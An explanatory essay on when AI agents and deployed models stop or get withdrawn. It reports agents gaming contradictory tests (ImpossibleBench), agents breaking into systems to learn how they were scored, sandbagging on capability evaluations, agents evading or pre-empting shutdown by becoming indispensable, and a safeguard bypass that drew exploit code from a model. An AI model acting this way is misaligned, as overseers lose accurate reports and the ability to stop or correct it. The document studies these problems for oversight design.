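An agent that keeps searching wastes calls, but its operator can see that the task is unfinished. If the agent instead makes the check pass without doing the task, the operator may never find out. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this behaviour with coding tasks whose tests contradict their specifications.

Suppose the specification asks for a function that rounds prices down, but a test expects 9.99 to become 10. A program that follows the specification fails the test. If the agent passes, it must have departed from the specification, perhaps by editing the test or adding a special case for 9.99. In ordinary coding tasks, someone has to inspect the program to detect such shortcuts, but when a test contradicts the specification, the pass rate equals the rate of cheating.

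*ImpossibleBench* reports that frontier models frequently cheated on these tasks, and that stronger models generally cheated more. In the search experiment, by contrast, the strongest model handled failure best. An agent with a broken search tool had no test to exploit, and its best option was to answer from memory. A more capable model may be better at finding whatever way to finish is available, which would reconcile the two results.

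Whether such a pass counts as cheating depends on the instructions. If a user's only completion condition is "all tests pass", an agent that changes the program to suit a faulty test has done what the user asked. The user can avoid this by stating that the specification takes priority over the tests and by giving the agent a way to report a conflict, such as the "impossible" verdict in Claude Code's goal mode.

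This kind of cheating is hard to notice in summary figures. Suppose one task in twenty is impossible, and an agent honestly completes 90% of the others. Its success rate should be 85.5%. If it also fakes completing half of the impossible tasks, the operator sees a rate of 88%, and the agent looks slightly better than it is.

Agents can also target the scoring process. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that agents in a security evaluation had broken into an outside company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

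### What should giving up cost?

Reporting failure is the honest response to an impossible task, but an agent also needs a rule for when to do it. Kolobov and colleagues let the agent stop at any time by paying a fixed penalty, D. The cost of being in a state s is then

J(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

Here C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum covers all the states it could lead to. The agent gives up when the expected cost of carrying on is at least D.

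Charging the penalty only when the agent enters a dead end has two problems. The agent may not know in advance which states are dead ends, and Kolobov and colleagues show that the resulting costs can be perverse. Suppose the penalty D is 100, and the only available action costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal and a 99% chance of leading to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so a state with some chance of success would count as worse than a dead end. Letting the agent stop in any state for 100 fixes this. But the agent may then give up on a task that is still possible, so an operator shouldn't assume that an abandoned task was impossible.

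A small example from the same paper shows how much depends on D. An agent can take a gamble that costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, with a dead end otherwise, or a safe route that costs 3 and always succeeds. The paper works through D = 4, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

| Penalty D | Cost of giving up now | Expected cost of the gamble | Cost of the safe route | Best choice |
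|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Give up |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Gamble |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Gamble or safe route |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Safe route |

With D = 1, the agent abandons a task it could certainly have completed. With D = 4, it has no preference between succeeding half the time and succeeding always. When D is above 4, it always takes the safe route.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. Above it, the agent first maximises its chance of success and uses cost only to choose between plans that are equally likely to succeed. The researchers know of no principled way to set D, but the value they chose by inspection, 500, was high enough in all their test problems.

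An agent works forever only if the penalty for giving up is high and it mistakenly believes that it can still succeed. If it knows that it is in a dead end, the expected cost of reaching the goal is infinite, so it gives up immediately at any finite penalty D.

Suppose an agent believes that every search costs 1 and has a 1% chance of success, however many have already failed. Even after a thousand failures, it still expects to need a hundred more searches. If D = 99, it gives up before the first search. If D = 101, it keeps searching until it succeeds, which means it will search forever if the tool is permanently broken.

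An agent that learns from failure behaves less abruptly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the tool works, and that a working tool finds the answer in half of all searches. After n failures, the probability that the tool works is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). Another search is worth its cost of 1 only if D is greater than 2(1 + 2ⁿ), which gives the following results:

| Penalty D | Failed searches before giving up | Chance of abandoning a working tool |
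|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 20 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.2% |

Even with a penalty of a million, this agent would stop after nineteen failures. Stopping after five, as in the search experiment, would be right for any D from just above 34 to 66.

The calculation helps only if the agent acts on it, and language-model agents may not. In one condition, Zhang and colleagues told agents that a correct answer earned 1 point and each search or lookup lost them 0.05. The three small models still tended to wait for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 98.5% of the questions where the tool failed throughout. It averaged 66.3% success across all six patterns, compared with 61.1% on the same questions when the scaffold forced it to stop, though fixes to the answer format gave the version with the penalty some advantage. The penalty mostly made Claude Haiku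 4.5 answer before time ran out, and did not make it stop more often after a longer run of failures.

The theory also assumes that the agent can't fake success. Suppose an agent loses 1 by faking a pass and a further 50 if it is caught, which happens 20% of the time. Its expected loss from faking is then 11. An agent that knows it has reached a dead end will report failure if D = 8 but fake the result if D = 20. To prevent faking, the designer has to keep D below 11, but a penalty that low would make the learning agent give up after at most three failed searches and abandon a working tool at least one time in eight. Better detection eases this conflict. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the expected loss from faking is 26, so the designer can set D at 20 without making faking worthwhile.

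## Can a deployed model suppress the signal that should withdraw it?

An agent that fakes a pass defeats the completion condition of a single task. A deployed prediction model can defeat the sunset condition on its whole deployment without faking anything, because people act on its predictions and so change the outcomes it is scored on.

Rules that withdraw a model when its measured performance falls too low are a common proposal in medicine. *High Time for Pathology AI*, for example, recommends stop thresholds that suspend a tool when safety is at risk. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write such rules as explicit logic. Their system raises an alarm about a model in use if its performance on recent patients reaches a set floor, if it drops too far below the approved level, or if the incoming data change too much. They tested the system on hospital records of sepsis, a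 life-threatening reaction to infection. In the last round, the system rejected a new model that caught only 42.8% of cases against a floor of 65%, and also raised an alarm about the released model. But these were simulated deployments on existing records, so the models could not affect anyone's treatment, whereas models used in a working hospital can.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate may make default more likely.

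Machine learning normally selects the model with the fewest errors on existing data. If predictions are performative, the errors that matter are those on the data that appear after deployment, and those data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged. They give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model, roughly that outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the predictions.

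A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose 60% of a group of patients die with a treatment and 90% die without it, and doctors withhold the treatment whenever the predicted risk of death is above 75%. If the model predicts 60%, the doctors treat the patients and 60% die. If it predicts 90%, the doctors withhold treatment and 90% die. Both predictions are exactly right and retraining would change neither, but the second leads to 30 more deaths per hundred patients.

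Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but notes that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that accuracy is a weaker sign of quality when predictions influence the data, because a predictor can do well either by predicting better or by steering people's behaviour.

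### A flag that makes itself accurate

Suppose a hospital uses a model that flags some patients as hopeless, and must withdraw the model if fewer than 70% of flagged patients die. As before, 60 of every 100 flagged patients would die with treatment and 90 without it.

Suppose a model flags patients as likely to die, and a rule withdraws the model if fewer than 70% of the flags in a batch of 100 are correct. If doctors ignore the flags and treat everyone, about 60% are correct, and the rule withdraws the model in about 97% of batches. If doctors withhold treatment from every flagged patient, 90% are correct, because the 30 extra deaths per batch count as correct predictions. The chance of withdrawal is then less than one in a million. Withholding treatment from only a third of flagged patients is enough to raise the expected accuracy to 70%.

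The doctors could start treating flagged patients again, and the score would then fall, so this isn't a dead end by the exact definition. But the score gives them no reason to do so, because it looks like evidence that they were right to stop treating those patients.

A hospital that tested the flag on treated patients before using it would have found the 60% and presumably rejected it. The failure can therefore happen only if the hospital approves the flag carelessly or judges it by some other measure. In medicine that measure is often the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts death, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

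The AUC can rise for the same reason as the accuracy. Suppose the hospital also has 100 unflagged patients. Doctors always treat these patients, and 20 of them die. Withholding treatment from the flagged patients then raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85.

### When a better score means harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. In their main example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now treating the wrong patients. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the AUC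 stays good.

Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case. The treatment, the outcome and the one feature that the model uses each have two possible values, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC changes, that group must have moved further from the other or closer to it, so the direction of the change shows whether the deployment helped or harmed:

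| Whom doctors treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The hopeless flag belongs in the first row. A rule that withdraws a model when its AUC falls would be wrong in half of these cases. If the treatment benefits both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC can't fall, so the rule could never trigger.

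In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful deployments that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Some occurred even when the treatment helped one group and harmed the other. They have not extended the proofs to models with many features or to hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, as most do. They advise against relying on the table for new models and present it as a way to look for past harm from models that nobody evaluated properly beforehand.

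Calibration is a more informative check in this example. A model is calibrated if, for example, among patients given a 60% risk of death, 60% die. Once doctors withhold treatment, 90% of the flagged patients die, so a model that put their risk at 60% is no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either doctors treat the same patients as before or the changes in treatment had no effect.

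But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which would raise the predicted risk to 90% and stop the check from flagging a problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. These patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital will not find out that it could save some future patients with the same condition.

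### A useful warning that looks wrong

The opposite happens when a prediction leads doctors to prevent the event. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as about to go into septic shock, and 80 of them would do so without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 50 of those cases, so only 30 patients go into shock. The warnings now appear to be only 30% accurate, and the hospital withdraws the model under a rule that requires 70%. If the hospital keeps the model running without showing its warnings to anyone, 80 of every 100 flagged patients go into shock, and the model qualifies for use again.

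Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They changed the records to show doctors treating more of the patients the model flagged and preventing some of the predicted events. The more often doctors intervened and the better the treatment worked, the further the measured AUC fell, although the model had not changed.

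A low score can therefore come from a bad model or from a good one that doctors act on. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold of 25% would keep both the sepsis warning and a useless model in use.

### Estimating what would have happened

One remedy is to score the model against the outcome patients would have had if doctors had acted differently. For the sepsis warning, this is the outcome without extra treatment. For the hopeless flag, it is the outcome with treatment, because the hospital already observes the outcome without it.

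*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction can decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment after five days. Four of the methods give more weight to patients whose treatment was less likely. If patients of a certain kind have only a 20% chance of going without a follow-up, each one who goes without counts five times, once for themselves and once for each of four similar patients who had a follow-up.

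The weighting works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. In ordinary practice, the hospital must also have recorded everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which no one can verify from the data. Feng and colleagues note that a more accurate model makes the first condition more likely to fail. If doctors withhold treatment from every patient flagged as hopeless, there are no treated patients in that group to weight more heavily, and no statistical method can recover the missing 60% from the hospital's current data alone.

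In simulations, Feng and colleagues suddenly raised patients' risk and recorded how soon each method raised an alarm. A check that ignored the effect of the predictions was the fastest when risk rose for everyone, partly because deployment alone had already lowered its score, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Among the methods that corrected for this effect, the one most likely to detect the change tested whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It needs no weights, but its result is harder to interpret than an ordinary accuracy score. Choosing treatments partly at random sped up detection only when the added risk affected patients with a follow-up, who were rarer in ordinary practice.

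Ansari and colleagues correct the score directly. For the sepsis warning, their formula amounts to

corrected accuracy = (events observed + events prevented) / patients warned

With 30 events observed and 50 prevented, this gives the correct 80%. The hospital can't observe the prevented events, so it has to estimate how many there were from the effect of the treatment and the number of extra patients treated. If it believes that treatment lowers the risk of shock by 30 percentage points instead of 50, the corrected accuracy is 60% and the rule withdraws a good model.

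In their simulations, the corrected scores stayed close to the true ones, while the uncorrected share of warnings that came true was off by about 65%. The method assumes that the model affects doctors only through its warnings and makes one prediction per patient. It also needs an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes a related approach, in which a model built before a new treatment arrived predicts how patients would have done without it. The paper calls the conditions this approach needs largely untestable and easily violated.

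### Withholding predictions at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding the prediction from doctors for a random share of patients. Because the groups are random, any difference in outcomes between them must come from showing the prediction or from luck.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many patients a similar test needs. In their version, the hospital assigns the predictions themselves at random before it has a model at all, and checks whether outcomes differ. If a and b are the event rates in the two groups, the number of patients needed in each is about

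N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.841 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula assumes that predictions have the same effect on all kinds of patients. For the hopeless flag and some milder versions of it, it gives the following numbers:

| Deaths with the flag hidden | Deaths with the flag shown | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 16 |
| 60% | 70% | 175 |
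| 60% | 65% | 720 |
| 60% | 62% | 4,570 |

At these sample sizes, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so a test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many patients. A hospital that adds ten patients a month to each group would reach 16 per group in under two months but would need six years to reach 720. A flag that causes two extra deaths per hundred patients could stay in use for decades before such a test found the harm.

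How hard it is to justify withholding predictions depends on whether they help or harm patients, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. Hiding ten "hopeless" flags saves three lives on average, while hiding ten sepsis warnings leads to five more cases of shock. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random, which is harder to justify because some patients would be labelled "hopeless" by chance. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding predictions becomes more troubling once a model is part of standard care and doctors rely on it.

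### Measuring the effect of the decision

van Amsterdam and colleagues would shift the focus from accuracy to what happens to patients. They consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which caregivers have access to the model. A rule could then withdraw the model if patients do worse where doctors use it. For the hopeless flag, the comparison would be 90 deaths against 60, and the rule would fire even though the flag is 90% accurate.

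Such trials need more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the standard correction multiplies the number of patients needed by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three. Balcarcel and colleagues also point out that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

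Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes in care during the same period can hide the model's effect or be mistaken for it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the model's cut-off, who get the intervention, with nearly identical patients just below it, who don't. The study doesn't require withholding the intervention from anyone who would otherwise get it, and the proposed version works even if the model keeps learning. But it provides little evidence about patients far from the cut-off, who may respond differently to treatment.

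### Evidence from hospitals

There is little direct evidence of this from real deployments. The results of van Amsterdam, Feng and Ansari and their colleagues come from proofs and simulations. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024, so many hospitals wouldn't notice the effect.

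*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracks four deployed systems over 18 to 24 months. The sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and its calibration shifted in a way that usually means a model is predicting too many events. Successful treatment would produce this pattern, but so would other causes, and the decline was most strongly associated with missing input data. Kopanitsa cautions that a model's warnings can change the outcomes used to audit it, but the study doesn't isolate that effect.

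Two randomised trials from 2026 test parts of the argument. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ambulance dispatchers who saw a model's risk scores prioritised the highest-risk patient in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% for those who didn't. Predictions can evidently change decisions a great deal. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* tested a model that predicts the loss of a transplanted kidney. The model reached an AUC of 0.923 in 76 patients, so a withdrawal rule based on accuracy would have kept it in use. But the trial found no benefit, perhaps because most of the doctors rarely used the score.

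The best evidence for self-fulfilling prophecies concerns human predictions. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. In 913 cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of recovery with continued support, but all the experts who reviewed the case agreed in only 227. The experts' typical estimate was below 1%. They knew that the patients had died, and no one can check their estimates.

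*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* avoids the problem by studying 101 patients in German hospitals whose life support continued for at least four weeks. No patient with two or more unfavourable signs in the first two weeks had a good outcome. This suggests some pessimistic predictions are right even when nobody acts on them. But only about 33 patients had a good outcome, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 9%.

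### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also tie decisions to measured performance, but in their case a high score triggers action. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help substantially with making a weapon, at which a developer commits to pausing or adding safeguards. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development at its "critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

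The score depends on the tested model's effort, so a low score shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. They may have prompted it badly, its safety training may have made it refuse, or it may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). In each case, the model could be past the threshold without triggering the pause. Unlike the hopeless flag, a low score doesn't change whether the model has the ability, so a better test could still reveal it.

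Developers' policies mostly address the first two causes. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires tests on versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities. It also calls for testers to allow for abilities that further training and expert prompting could add. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a research subject but sets no threshold for it. An early alert leaves a margin for abilities that tests miss, but a model that recognises a test and holds back could also stay below the alert threshold.

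## What if stopping depends on people who rely on the system?

Some stopping conditions depend on people rather than on a measurement of the system. A company may plan to retire a model when few people use it, a hospital may plan to stop using a scheduling agent once staff can do the scheduling themselves, and an operator may let an agent run until a supervisor tells it to stop. Using the system can change what people want, what they can do without it and what they know about it, so it can affect whether these conditions are ever met.

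A stopping condition that depends on these people can become harder to meet without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose 12 of a hospital's 20 planners can draw up a rota by hand, and the scheduling agent's mandate ends once 15 can. New planners used to learn by doing the job, but now the agent does it, so nobody learns, and a tenth of the skilled planners leave each year. After five years about seven are left, so the hospital is eight short of the 15 it needs, up from three. The condition could still be met if the agent left some rotas for people to practise on, but its instructions don't require it to.

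### An obedient agent that is too costly to stop

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models a simple shutdown decision. The agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, the agent decides whether to comply, and the system then shuts down or keeps running. The outcome has some value to the person, where zero is neutral. One example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could make a shutdown request less likely by shaping the conversation, or evade one by opening a new chat window.

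They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has created always shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever letting it continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down, given what the person can observe.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero.

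Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent has an expected value of at least zero for the person. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person requests shutdown and the obedient agent complies. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an expected value of at least zero under the caution condition.

The vigilance condition matters for the rule "stop when the supervisor says so". An agent that hides its mistakes from the supervisor fails this condition, even if it would immediately obey a request to stop.

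Caution closes a different loophole. An agent can be obedient, keep the person fully informed and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an accounting agent might convert a firm's records into a format that only it can read, and then start doing the accounts badly. The numbers below are invented:

| Agent | Value if it keeps running | Value if it shuts down | Must a vigilant user request shutdown? | Cautious? |
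|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 7 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Harmful | −3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful and indispensable | −3 | −10 | No | No |

The user would lose 7 by stopping either the useful agent or the indispensable one, so the user has equal reason to keep each. But the user is 7 above the neutral level with the useful agent and 3 below it with the indispensable one.

### Manipulation and ordinary usefulness

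An agent can therefore be extremely valuable and still be cautious. The test compares how people would fare without the agent to a neutral level that someone has to choose. Suppose a new bridge puts a ferry out of business and later closes, leaving the town worse off than it was with the ferry. If the neutral level is the town with its ferry, the bridge fails the test even though nobody was manipulated, but it passes if the neutral level is a town with no crossing.

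Carey and Everitt define their conditions by behaviour and consequences, not intentions. This makes the conditions easier to test, but an agent can then fail the caution test just by being useful. The hospital's scheduling agent might fail it because the planners have forgotten how to work without it. Better evidence of manipulation would be actions that make stopping harder without improving the service, such as withholding documentation that a replacement would need or exaggerating the dangers of a shutdown.

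An agent can also meet all three conditions and still manipulate people. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. The person is better off overall, so vigilance doesn't require a shutdown request. Caution also depends on the average value of shutting down, so an agent can count as cautious even though stopping it at the wrong moment would do serious harm. For example, if shutting down has a value of 1 nine times out of ten and −5 otherwise, the average is 0.4 and the agent counts as cautious.

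Weaker definitions rule out less. Non-obstruction, for example, requires that people do at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down, even if their preferences change. Carey and Everitt prove that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the change in preferences doesn't make people less vigilant. It therefore allows an agent to become indispensable. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, require only that an agent shut down eventually, and they acknowledge that it could meanwhile resist by inappropriately influencing the decision to stop it.

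A designer can't easily build in vigilance or caution, because both depend on what is good for the person. If the designer could specify that exactly, the agent could pursue it directly, and instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as rewarding an agent for keeping its effects small or reversible. For the scheduling agent, this might mean leaving the planners enough rotas to stay in practice.

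### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period.

Many users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, GPT-4o was available by default to all paying users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

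GPT-4o now had a sunset condition based on usage, though OpenAI hadn't announced a threshold. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models offered the warmth, creative help and customisation that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Whether 0.1% is small depends on what it is compared with. Among 100 million daily users, it is 100,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. The percentage can also fall without anyone leaving. If 100,000 people keep using the model while the total number of users grows from 50 million to 100 million, their share drops from 0.2% to 0.1%.

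OpenAI's decisions also affected usage. It chose which model was the default, and in September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. As Wu notes, this became part of the dispute, and it gave people who valued GPT-4o for such conversations less reason to choose it. The low figure may still reflect a real preference for newer models, but a usage threshold is a weak constraint on a company that can influence usage this much. The opposite rule, keeping a model until nobody uses it, would let one user prevent its retirement indefinitely.

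The retirement covered only ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the models remained available through the API, which lets other companies' software use them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027.

### Attachment without any aim

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are not typical users.

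Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Users wrote about companionship, but they also doubted that newer models were adequate replacements and objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest can be understood as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. The posts about work in Lai's sample suggest that grief was only part of the reason.

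People can become attached to a model that has no aim of attracting them. They campaign to save old cinemas and cancelled television series, which have no aims. They could become just as loyal to a model simply because its developer trained it to give replies that people like. Posts from GPT-4o's users show that many wanted to keep it, but they can't show that the model was trying to bring this about.

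The protest brought the model back within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT for about six months. OpenAI then retired it again despite a petition with over 21,000 signatures, according to Entrepreneur. Some users had prepared by building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 found the campaign still active. Its article, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could run it.

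Reliance therefore delayed the retirement but did not make it impossible, because OpenAI could have withdrawn the model at any time. OpenAI also reduced what users stood to lose, which is the aim of the caution condition, by improving GPT-4o's successors before retiring it.

### Who has a duty to stop an AI system?

OpenAI could decide for itself when to retire GPT-4o. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI to see when they require anyone to stop a system. Only seven contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Of these, only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it.

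The survey isn't exhaustive, and its total depends on what it counts. Nine of the forty are technical standards or corporate frameworks, and another thirteen are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation.

The EU act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure, but gives no public authority the power to use it. A deployer, such as a hospital or bank, must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system may create a risk even when used as the provider instructs. The organisation that has come to rely on the system therefore has to decide whether to stop using it. Perez notes that deployers can't inspect the model and have to depend on the provider's account of it.

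Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Claude and Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements using a set procedure. Perez then excluded cases where AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system.

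| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Not stopped: nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| Not stopped: a way to stop the system existed but nobody used it | 340 |
| Not stopped: the necessary technology was missing | 126 |
| Stopped by a private organisation's decision, such as a product withdrawal | 76 |
| Stopped by a government agency | 58 |
| Stopped by a court | 41 |
| Stopped by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
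| Stopped by a technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

One of Perez's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk that defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, and defendants challenged it, but it stayed in use because it had become part of the courts' routine and no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. A system can therefore stay in use without resisting interruption. Perez found only two incidents in which a system did resist. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

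The 80% figure doesn't measure how many harmful systems stayed in use, because Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. A fatal car crash that was over in seconds therefore counts as "not stopped". The database also leaves out many harms that someone quietly prevented. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible.

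The reasons in the table are even less certain. Perez treated harmful AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in the law, and treating it as a technical problem would move many cases to a different category. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but absent, 35 involved agents that acted over several steps with little supervision, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical. Giving officials more authority would therefore probably help less with such agents than with the other systems in the database.

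### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a widely available model within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity organisations. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

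This stop was easier than withdrawing a model people had relied on for a year, because the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models remained available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the concern involved a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling the model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law.

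Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the models returned. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

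Perez thinks AI laws almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based return. Aviation has clearer rules. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting an end date. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again, so an airline could check whether an aircraft qualified. The order against Fable 5, by contrast, is unpublished, and the account of what satisfied the government comes mainly from Anthropic.

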